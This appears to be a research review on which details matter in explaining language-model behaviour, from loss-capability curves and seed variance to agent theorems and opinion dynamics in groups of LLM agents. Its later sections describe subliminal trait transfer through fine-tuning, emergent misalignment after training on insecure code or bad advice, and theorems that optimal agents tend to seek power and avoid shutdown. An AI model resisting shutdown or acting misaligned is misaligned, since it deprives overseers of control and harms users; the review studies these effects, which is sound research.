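Near the threshold, a minimal-model explanation can't explain why one particular network has an ability, because it would have to show that the network's random seed is irrelevant. Let Y be whether a network acquires the ability, T its size, data and training settings, and D its seed. If half of the networks with the same T acquire it, P(Y | T) is 0.5. But repeating the same training with the same seed gives practically the same network, so P(Y | T, D) is close to 0 or 1. T therefore doesn't screen off the seed, which means the seed is relevant to whether that network has the ability.

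The fraction of networks that succeed, however, hardly depends on which seeds someone uses. If the true rate is 50%, a new set of 200 seeds will usually give a result within about 7 percentage points of it. A theory that ignores the particular seeds could therefore still explain the fraction and how it changes with size. Fisher's argument about the sex ratio similarly explains why about half of all lambs are male but not why a particular lamb is. Likewise, when a magnet cools without an external field, tiny disturbances can determine whether it magnetizes up or down. Its universality class explains how the strength of the magnetization grows but not its direction.

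The limit matters less far from the threshold. If 99% of networks of a certain size succeed, their size and training explain most of why any one of them succeeds. Near the threshold, we would also need to know something about the individual network, such as which grammatical rule it began to follow early in training. If, given this fact, the seed made no further difference to whether the network succeeded, the explanation could still leave out nearly everything else about the network.

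Zhao and colleagues measured how the fraction of successful networks changes with size, but they didn't derive this relationship from a simpler model. The fraction is also hard to measure for the largest language models, because companies can't afford to train them hundreds of times with different seeds.

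## Does equal loss mean equal behaviour?

The developers of a language model know its loss from pre-training, the long initial training on general text, even if they can afford to train the model only once. If the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on affected its abilities only through this loss, developers who knew the loss would learn nothing more about those abilities from the size or the amount of text.

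### One curve for many sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that language models with equal loss do equally well on tests if they share an architecture, a body of training text and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Suppose the irreducible loss in the scaling formula is 1.8 and both exponents are 1/3. A small model might have a loss of 2.2 because its limited size adds 0.3 and its limited data adds 0.1. A model with 27 times as many parameters and a 27th of the data would also have a loss of 2.2, but its size would add 0.1 and its data 0.3. If Du and colleagues are right, the two models should do equally well on tests despite these differences.

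They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 sets of questions, including reading comprehension, general knowledge and mathematics. When they plotted the scores against the loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave much the same result. So did published figures for the LLaMA models, except early in the training of the largest one.

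On four of the tests, models of all sizes scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore depend on the loss that models of that size reach.

It isn't obvious that pre-training loss should predict so much. A model's loss ℓ on the correct answer to a question determines the probability it gives that answer, which is exp(−ℓ). But pre-training loss is an average over all the training text, very little of which concerns any particular question.

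Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which details matter by changing them one at a time. They used more than 6,000 saved states of models to relate the loss on general text to the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the model's size, the learning rate or the length of text it reads at once did not move the resulting curve. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved it only slightly.

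Two models trained on different text can have almost the same loss on one collection of text but different losses on particular kinds of questions. One 417-million-parameter model was trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and another on a version of the Pile, a more varied collection. On a third collection, their losses were almost the same, 3.29 and 3.32. But the model trained on C4 had a lower loss on questions about everyday events (2.95 against 3.26), and the model trained on the Pile had a lower loss on exam questions (4.46 against 5.33).

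This is good evidence for irrelevance because it comes from interventions and specifies that the irrelevance holds only for models with the same training text. The irrelevance is only approximate, though. A transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text both reached a loss of 2.90 on it, but their losses on a set of easy science questions were 5.73 and 5.27.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, already assume that this result holds, and call it the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). This lets them compare designs by training very small models, without testing what larger versions can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that test scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Models of all sizes could still share a curve that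 isn't a straight line, so this finding doesn't refute the correspondence. But they also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely alter the trend, so the correspondence may hold under a narrower range of conditions than it appears to.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, had already produced counterexamples. They generated artificial text from known rules, which allowed them to calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained networks until they almost reached it. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's internal activity to identify the grammatical categories behind a sentence:

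| Network | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores. At nearly the same loss, larger networks scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher than smaller ones, depending on the kind of text. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

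Liu, Xie and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, multiplies its input by uv and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. The total curvature at such a point is u² + v², which is 2 if both weights are 1 but about 100 if u is 10 and v is 0.1. Adding 0.1 to v raises the output by 10% in the flatter network and doubles it in the other. The two networks give identical answers before this change, but further training would affect them differently.

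Real text is never fully predictable, so training keeps making small random changes to the weights even when the loss is as low as it can get. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that this noise gradually moves a network towards flatter minima. In their experiments, flatness correlated with better performance on later tasks, but they prove a link only for a simple language of matching brackets.

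Du and colleagues reply that the theory applies only near the lowest possible loss, which large language models don't reach. They also point out that they only gave the models questions to answer, whereas Liu, Xie and colleagues trained their networks further for each task.

Newer results make this reply less convincing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same ordinary text with different optimizers. Their losses were 1.606 and 1.602, but they scored 44% and 59% on school mathematics problems. The second model also had a higher average over eight tests (40.3% against 37.1%), although it did worse on one set of difficult science questions.

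The second optimizer, called Nexus, favours changes to the weights that help with several kinds of text at once. Suppose that there are K kinds of text, that each has its own best setting of the weights, and that the loss for each is a parabola with curvature a. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss on a new kind of text is then

training loss + a·σ²/K

where σ² measures how far apart the best settings are. Two models can have the same training loss and different values of σ². Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that the optimizer's settings made no difference, but they tried only common ones and allowed that an unusual method might behave differently.

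More ordinary choices, such as weight decay and model shape, can also matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay. Some had similar losses but different scores on later tasks, and in some comparisons the model with the lower loss did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 layers to one with 256 layers that are half as wide, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The wider model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on tests.

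Two networks with the same loss can therefore still behave differently because of their optimizer or shape. Loss and one more number, such as flatness or σ², might together account for these differences. Most other details would then be irrelevant, and the mistake would have been to expect loss alone to be enough.

### Rare behaviour and average loss

Any explanation based on average loss would miss some behaviours. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and one network's loss on those tokens is 5 nats higher than another's. The first network then gives the correct token a probability about 150 times lower, but its average loss is only 0.00005 nats higher. Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat a gap 80 times larger (0.004) as negligible.

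So whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what we are trying to explain. The chemical difference between water and gasoline has no effect on the shape of their flow between two walls, but it explains why gasoline burns and water doesn't.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how far a single skill can depart from the average. They trained transformers on records of chess games and chose one skill, responding to check, which a player faces on about 7% of boards. The replies to check stayed in the input, but Marosi and Antal left some or all of them out of the loss, so training didn't reward predicting them. They compared transformers with the same background loss, which is the loss on everything else.

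One transformer with 64 million parameters was never trained to predict the replies. By the end of training, it gave about half its probability in these positions to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained one. In smaller transformers, leaving out an equal share of randomly chosen moves had no such effect.

If training includes a fraction f of the replies, a short formula gives the odds that the transformer escapes from check legally:

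odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

All three odds are taken at the same background loss. Suppose a normally trained transformer escapes legally 95% of the time (odds of 19), and one trained on none of the replies does so 50% of the time (odds of 1). A transformer trained on 10% of the replies should then have odds of 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8, or a probability of about 74%. The formula predicted the results for 15 small chess transformers very closely, without any fitted constants.

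The transformer's size hardly mattered once the background loss and f were known. With 10% of the replies included, transformers had to reach a background loss about 0.3 to 0.5 nats lower before they acquired the skill, whether they had 10 million or 3 billion parameters. This is a good example of irrelevance for one behaviour, but the formula was much less accurate for several skills outside chess unless Marosi and Antal fitted extra constants.

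They also tested how much data a network needed to learn a skill once its training included the missing examples. Among networks that scored near the bottom at first, the initial score ranked 53% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well normally trained networks performed at the same background loss ranked 85% correctly. Two networks can therefore be equally bad at a skill but need very different amounts of data to learn it.

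### A hundred copies of BERT

Changing only the random seed can change a behaviour that the usual test doesn't measure. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

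All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights. They differed only in the starting values of a final classifying layer and in the random batches of training examples (*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, 2023). The copies that failed treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words, while the others used its grammar. Later work found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, with a ridge of higher loss between them.

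Seeds can also differ in score because of which questions a test happens to include. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the smaller version of BERT on another task and found that their error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. It estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test questions. The spread of 1.2 points on McCoy's standard test may therefore come largely from the choice of questions, but a spread of 66 points is far too large to explain this way.

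In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. People often treat these models as interchangeable, but some behave badly in use. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in medical imaging, genomics, language and the prediction of illness from health records.

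### A love of cats, passed on through numbers

A detail that makes no visible difference to a model's abilities can determine what it learns from another model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write lists containing only numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists sometimes also shows a preference for cats. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

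A short proof shows why the starting weights could matter:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher acquires the trait through a small gradient step Δ, which moves its weights in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest.
2. For any input, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The step changes the teacher's output by about Δ·g.
3. The student now learns to copy the teacher's output on that input. Gradient descent moves its weights by η·(Δ·g)·g, where η is the learning rate.
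4. The product of this movement with Δ is η·(Δ·g)², which can't be negative. For small steps, the student's trait therefore grows stronger or stays the same, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose there are two weights, with Δ = (3, 1) and g = (1, −1). Then Δ·g = 2, and the student moves by η·(2, −2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's step with Δ is 4η, so the trait still becomes stronger. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient for the same input, so copying the teacher could strengthen the trait, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

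The proof only partly explains the experiment. It covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes many. It also assumes that the teacher got its trait through a change in its weights, but an instruction to love cats doesn't change any weights.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If so, whether the trait passes on also depends on the fine-tuning method. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation applies there.

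### Bad advice and bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment seems to be the opposite case, in which the same behaviour appears despite many differences. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in smaller models, which they called model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study. They fine-tuned models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Models with as few as half a billion parameters showed the effect.

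*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three such organisms on 168 questions outside the subjects of their training. The organism trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sports one 27.3%. The paper also uses fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable. In nearly every pair, fine-tuning made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the acceptable one in all three organisms, even though the answers came from the medical one. This doesn't show that the same circuit caused the shift in all three.

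There is some evidence of a shared mechanism. A model's internal activity at one layer is a list of numbers h, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction d (of length 1) in this space that separates misaligned answers from ordinary ones. One can remove that direction by replacing h with

h − (h·d)·d

which leaves the activity in every perpendicular direction as it was. They found that a direction taken from one fine-tuned model could remove much of the misalignment from others that had learned from different bad advice.

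*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, but finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth during training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the responses had similar lengths but kept their meaning, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

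So the subject of the advice may barely affect whether misalignment appears, but the length of the responses affects how easily it goes away. A study that varied only the subject could have missed the effect of length.

A fruit fly helps to explain human biology because flies and humans inherited many of the same genes. A small model organism could likewise help to explain a large language model if both became misaligned through the same internal mechanism. This would be a common-features explanation, unlike that of the lattice gas, which can explain water's behaviour while being wrong about its molecules. So far, the model organisms look more like flies than like lattice gases. The behaviour recurs across them and there is some evidence of a mechanism, but nobody has derived why the remaining differences between the models should be irrelevant.

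The shared direction might still provide a minimal-model explanation for models with the same base. To test this, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice until their activity had moved equally far along d. If the copies then gave misaligned answers equally often, the subject of the advice would make no difference to that rate once the distance along d was fixed. Extending the test to other model families would be harder because each has its own internal space, often with a different number of dimensions, and a direction from one model has no automatic counterpart in another.

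## Can an agent's behaviour be explained without knowing its internals?

Some theorems about agents require no access to a model's internal activity, unlike the search for a shared direction behind misaligned answers. They have the form "any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design, has property X". Their premises don't include architecture, training method or weights, so the proof holds whatever these are. This shows that these details are irrelevant, with no need for averaging, rescaling or a universality class.

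Fisher's argument about the sex ratio has a similar structure, since selection favours the same ratio however a species determines sex. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) calls results of this kind "selection theorems".

Fisher describes the process that removes the alternatives, whereas a theorem about capable agents takes their performance as given. We may be able to infer from an agent's performance that it has property X, as we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the performance doesn't explain why the agent has X. To explain that, we have to add that training changes or discards agents that perform badly, which leaves agents with the property the theorem identifies.

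### Thermostats and doorstops

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room.

Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than their paper's title claims. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the proof shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as a model, but it can assign the same action to every state. If one button produces the same outcome whatever the system is doing, a regulator that always presses it is perfect, and we can't learn anything about the system by watching the regulator. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for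 Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that does cover them all. Suppose a room should stay between 19 and 25 degrees. It warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 24 and on when it reads 20. Once this cycle is running, the heater is on only when the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and off only when the room is between 21 and 24.

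An observer can therefore treat the thermostat's "on" state as a belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. This belief updates sensibly, because when the reading reaches 24, the thermostat switches to "off", which stands for a range that includes 24. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any regulator this way if the regulator can keep its system within the desired range from at least one starting point.

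The theorem also applies to a doorstop, whose only state stands for the unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but they call such a model trivial and say it belongs to the observer as much as to the object. This is how they deal with apparent counterexamples such as Beer's agents, which seem to do without internal models. A detective who rules out suspects one by one would have a much less trivial model.

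The theorem is very general because it assumes so little about the regulator, which may do no more than hold a door. To reach a stronger conclusion about agents, we have to assume they can do something harder.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can pursue many goals, some of which take several steps. By a world model they mean a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. Each of these is the probability P that a certain action in one state leads to a certain next state. Their theorem has three groups of assumptions:

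- **The environment** has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- **The goals** are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- **The agent** sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. This is the regret bound, and δ is the failure rate.

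Anyone who can see how such an agent would act for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.11. With goals a hundred times longer, it is at most about 0.011. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, with the original δ and n, the bound is 0.022, more than twice the probability itself, so the agent need not know much about that event.

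The method for extracting the model uses either-or goals. Suppose that a robot has a key that opens a stiff lock 30% of the time. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can commit itself to at most r successes in its next ten attempts, or to more than r. Its first action shows which it has chosen. The chances are as follows:

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better choice |
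|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

An optimal robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 3. Someone who sees this switch can work out that the key's success rate is between about 0.26 and 0.35, even if they know nothing about the lock. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide. A less reliable robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the range wider.

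The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, we can't infer any useful limits on the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. It would choose a key that works 60% of the time over one that works 50% of the time, but it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 10%.

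They also tested the method on agents that violate the regret bound. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low. This suggests that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when its assumptions fail, at least in small environments.

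### What the test goals assume

Later theorems relax several of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would contain no information about the environment.

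Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't fully see which state they are in. To meet the test goals in the proof, an agent only has to work out correctly which outcome is more likely. After its first choice, it can wander at random until it happens to try the key, since there is no time limit. Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if agents also have to be quick. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent that always sees the same thing can then be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment.

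So the test goals are close to questions about transition probabilities, and it isn't very surprising that an agent that answers them all correctly must have the probabilities. The theorem's premise is about behaviour, so the theorem isn't circular, but it would be more useful if the premise were about goals people actually give to agents.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a more ordinary agent, which maximises a single reward. In an environment with n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one action for each state. Before we know anything about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best, because relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Learning which policy is best therefore gives us n·log₂(m)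 bits of information. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for several ways of adding rewards over time.

For an environment with 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. A full world model would need 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 probabilities. An agent that performs one task perfectly therefore needs some knowledge of the environment, but far less than a complete model.

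Nayebi replaces the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with a limit on its average regret. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better side wins 75% of the time and the worse side 25%, choosing the worse side loses two thirds of what was achievable. An agent that loses 10% on average over such bets can therefore choose the worse side at most 15% of the time.

Bets also show when an agent needs memory. Suppose a light turns green with probability 0.9 after one sequence of events and 0.1 after another, and both sequences leave the agent looking at the same scene. If the two are equally common, an agent that can't tell them apart will win half of its bets on the light, while one that remembers which occurred will win 90%. Nayebi points out that this works only for distinctions that the tasks test. If no bet depends on which sequence occurred, an agent can forget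 it and perform just as well.

### Keeping options open

In the theorems about power-seeking, what turns out to be irrelevant is mostly the agent's goal. Some researchers expect that very capable AI agents would resist being shut down, whatever they were trying to achieve. Others regard this as a projection of human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, try to settle part of the disagreement with mathematics. (This is Alexander Turner, not the Edward Turner who fine-tuned models on bad advice.)

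Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single end state, where it stays forever. The other leads to a junction where it can choose any of three other end states. Each end state has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the second action is optimal with probability 3/4.

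The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Even the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution gives 3/4. If the second action led to 99 end states, the probability would be 99%.

As with world models, short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that maximises only its next reward compares the single end state with the junction, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the second action is optimal only half the time.

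The theorem doesn't need independent rewards. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the 10 goes to one of the three. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. The proof pairs these versions, since swapping some rewards in any version that favours the smaller set of options gives one that favours the larger set.

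"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average reward an agent could achieve over many possible goals. If each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one end state can expect 0.5, while one with a choice of three can expect 0.75. Being shut down usually counts as a single end state. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves the agent in one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

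This result concerns where optimal agents end up, not how they get there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others.

### Rewards that nobody draws at random

One objection is that developers don't shuffle rewards. If they give the single end state the highest reward in 90% of cases, the other action is optimal in only 10%, even though the theorem is still true. We can predict how agents will probably behave by counting reward functions only if each function is about equally likely to be used. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't favour gaining power. They may be right, but the theorem can't establish how good people are at designing rewards.

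Another objection, that trained systems don't act optimally, matters less. Suppose an agent in the example picks the best end state only 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Over all 24 assignments of rewards, it still ends up among the three 75% of the time, because its choice depends only on the rewards, not on which state has them. In 2022, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalised this idea, showing that many decision procedures that are far from optimal also tend to seek power if changing their goals can redirect them.

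However, not every procedure is like this. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action, and looks at the rewards only at the junction, will reach one of the three end states just half the time. An agent trained to go to the single end state when asked will go there regardless of how the rewards are assigned.

A trained network's goal is also unclear. Training uses reward as a number to change the weights, and the finished network need not pursue it. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár instead assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument uses a random goal that fits the training instead of a random reward, so it still depends on how likely training is to produce each goal.

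### Do language-model agents meet the premises?

The theorems of Richens and of Turner do well on two of the four conditions for a minimal-model explanation. They prove that some details are irrelevant instead of inferring this from experiments, and their assumptions state where the results hold. There is also a pattern to explain, although for power-seeking it is a pattern across goals more than across agents. There is usually no evidence that a particular language-model agent meets the assumptions.

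This evidence would be hard to get for the world-model theorem. An agent that browses the web sees only part of its environment, which changes constantly and has no list of states. The regret bound compares the agent with the best possible one, and nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do at, say, booking a complicated trip.

Small errors also limit what the theorem can guarantee. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of spoiling the whole task at each sub-goal. Its chance of completing n sub-goals without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, so 1 − δ shrinks as the goals get longer. The product (n − 1)(1 − δ) in the error bound then reaches a maximum of about 36, when n is about 100. For P = 0.5, the error bound therefore never falls below about 0.12, however long the goals are. The agent may well know the probability more accurately than the theorem can guarantee.

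No one seems to have published a measurement of the regret bound for a language-model agent, but two studies from 2026 address related questions. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem for agents that follow instructions in language. An agent that achieves only certain results needs an accurate model only of the actions that lead to them. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block when it is next to the block but not from across the room, so a partial model can leave out the second case.

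In simulated tasks with a robot arm, one study used language models both to choose which actions to consider and to predict their outcomes. A planner using this partial world model considered fewer actions and earned higher rewards than one using a full world model. This is evidence that partial models are useful, but it doesn't test whether an agent must have one to perform well, because the experimenters supplied the model.

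*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) examines programs that language models wrote to simulate small artificial environments. Between 82% and 88% of the programs were exactly right in four of the easier environments, about 10% in two harder ones, and none of 149 in a version of the game Minesweeper. An exact program didn't guarantee good results. In an environment called Four rooms, 40 of 49 programs were exact, but the agents that planned with them achieved a return of 0.049, compared with an optimum of 0.639. The agents were still weak at tracking their position and planning with limited computation.

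Finding a world model inside an agent doesn't confirm the theorem's premises, because the theorem infers the model from performance and having a model doesn't imply performance. An agent could know its environment perfectly and still exceed the regret bound, so poor performance on long tasks doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model.

An experimenter could test this directly in a small text game by setting the transition probabilities and calculating the best possible success rate. They could give a language-model agent the either-or goals about the stiff lock, see where it switches, and compare the result with the true probability. Rewording the game would show whether the result depends on the wording, which is irrelevant in the theorem.

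The same kind of game could test the power-seeking argument. The experimenter would give the agent a choice between one end state and a group of three, state the rewards, and repeat the game with every assignment of the rewards to the end states. If only the rewards guide its choice, the agent should end up in one of the three in about 75% of the games. If the experimenter described one of the end states as the agent being shut down, a departure from 75% would show that the description also influences the agent, and in which direction.

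## Do groups of AI agents follow simple models from physics?

A theorem about a single agent isn't enough to predict what a group of agents will do, because the agents may react to one another. Physicists have long studied a similar problem in magnets, where each atom tends to align with the rest, and social scientists have borrowed their models to describe how opinions spread. In the last few years, researchers have tested these models on groups of language-model agents.

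### A magnet made of opinions

The Curie-Weiss model is about the simplest model of a magnet. It resembles the Ising model, except that each arrow responds to the average of all the arrows instead of only to its neighbours. To turn it into a model of opinion, score each member of a group +1 or −1 depending on which of two options it supports, and let m be the average score. The group is evenly split when m is 0, and three quarters of it support the first option when m is 0.5. Members reconsider one at a time, and each then supports the first option with probability

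P(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh(b·m))

Here b measures how strongly members follow the majority. If b is 0, each member chooses at random between the two options. If b is very large, nearly all of them join the majority, however slim it is.

Members who reconsider have an average score of tanh(b·m), so the group settles where

m = tanh(b·m)

The behavior changes at b = 1. For b = 0.8, the only solution is m = 0. A majority of m = 0.5 produces new opinions that average 0.38, so it shrinks. For b = 1.2, the same majority produces new opinions that average 0.54, so it grows until m is about 0.66. If the other option starts ahead, m settles at about −0.66.

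Just above b = 1, m is about √(3(b − 1)). The power of ½, called a critical exponent, doesn't depend on the choice of tanh. Near m = 0, any smooth response that treats the two options alike and gradually flattens out is approximately b·m − c·m³ for some positive c, so the group settles at m = √((b − 1)/c). The rest of the response curve doesn't affect the exponent. This is a good minimal-model explanation, but it only works if everyone responds to the same average and nobody prefers either option.

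### Reading a list of friends

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested ten language models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Their agents have no memory. On its turn, an agent receives a prompt that lists all the other agents under random names, with the opinion each one supports, and then chooses which opinion to support. The opinions are just letters, such as k and z. Because language models often have a slight bias toward one letter, the experimenters swapped the letters at random. With "yes" and "no", the bias toward "yes" was too strong for swapping to remove.

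De Marzo and colleagues started groups of 50 agents from an even split and let each agent answer about ten times. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The tanh formula fitted the measured responses of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. When they plotted the responses against b·m instead of m, the curves for the other nine models fell onto a single curve.

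This collapse shows that the curves have the same shape, but b was fitted separately for each model, so we can't use the collapse to predict b for another model.

The behaviour of whole groups is a harder test. Full agreement requires b to be greater than 1. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2b), so a group of N agents should have about N·e^(−2b) dissenters. This number is one when b = ½·ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to reach agreement should grow logarithmically with the group's size when b is above this value, and exponentially when it is below. Groups of up to 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents closely followed the prediction for b = 3.75, though there was only one run at the largest size.

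For most of the models, however, b fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that b becomes too small for full agreement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The critical group size was generally larger for more capable models, and the researchers compare it with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups.

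### Why larger groups disagree

The Curie-Weiss model takes b as given, so it can't explain why b falls. De Marzo and colleagues suspected that the social setting mattered. When they asked the models only which of two letters was more frequent in a list, accuracy hardly depended on the list's length. Even when the two letters were nearly equally common, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time for lists of 51 letters and 80% for lists of 501.

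In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) gave GPT-4o both the list and the number of supporters of each opinion, and b stopped falling. It also did not fall when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. GPT-4o can apparently compare the two sides of a long list, but may not do so reliably unless the prompt asks it to.

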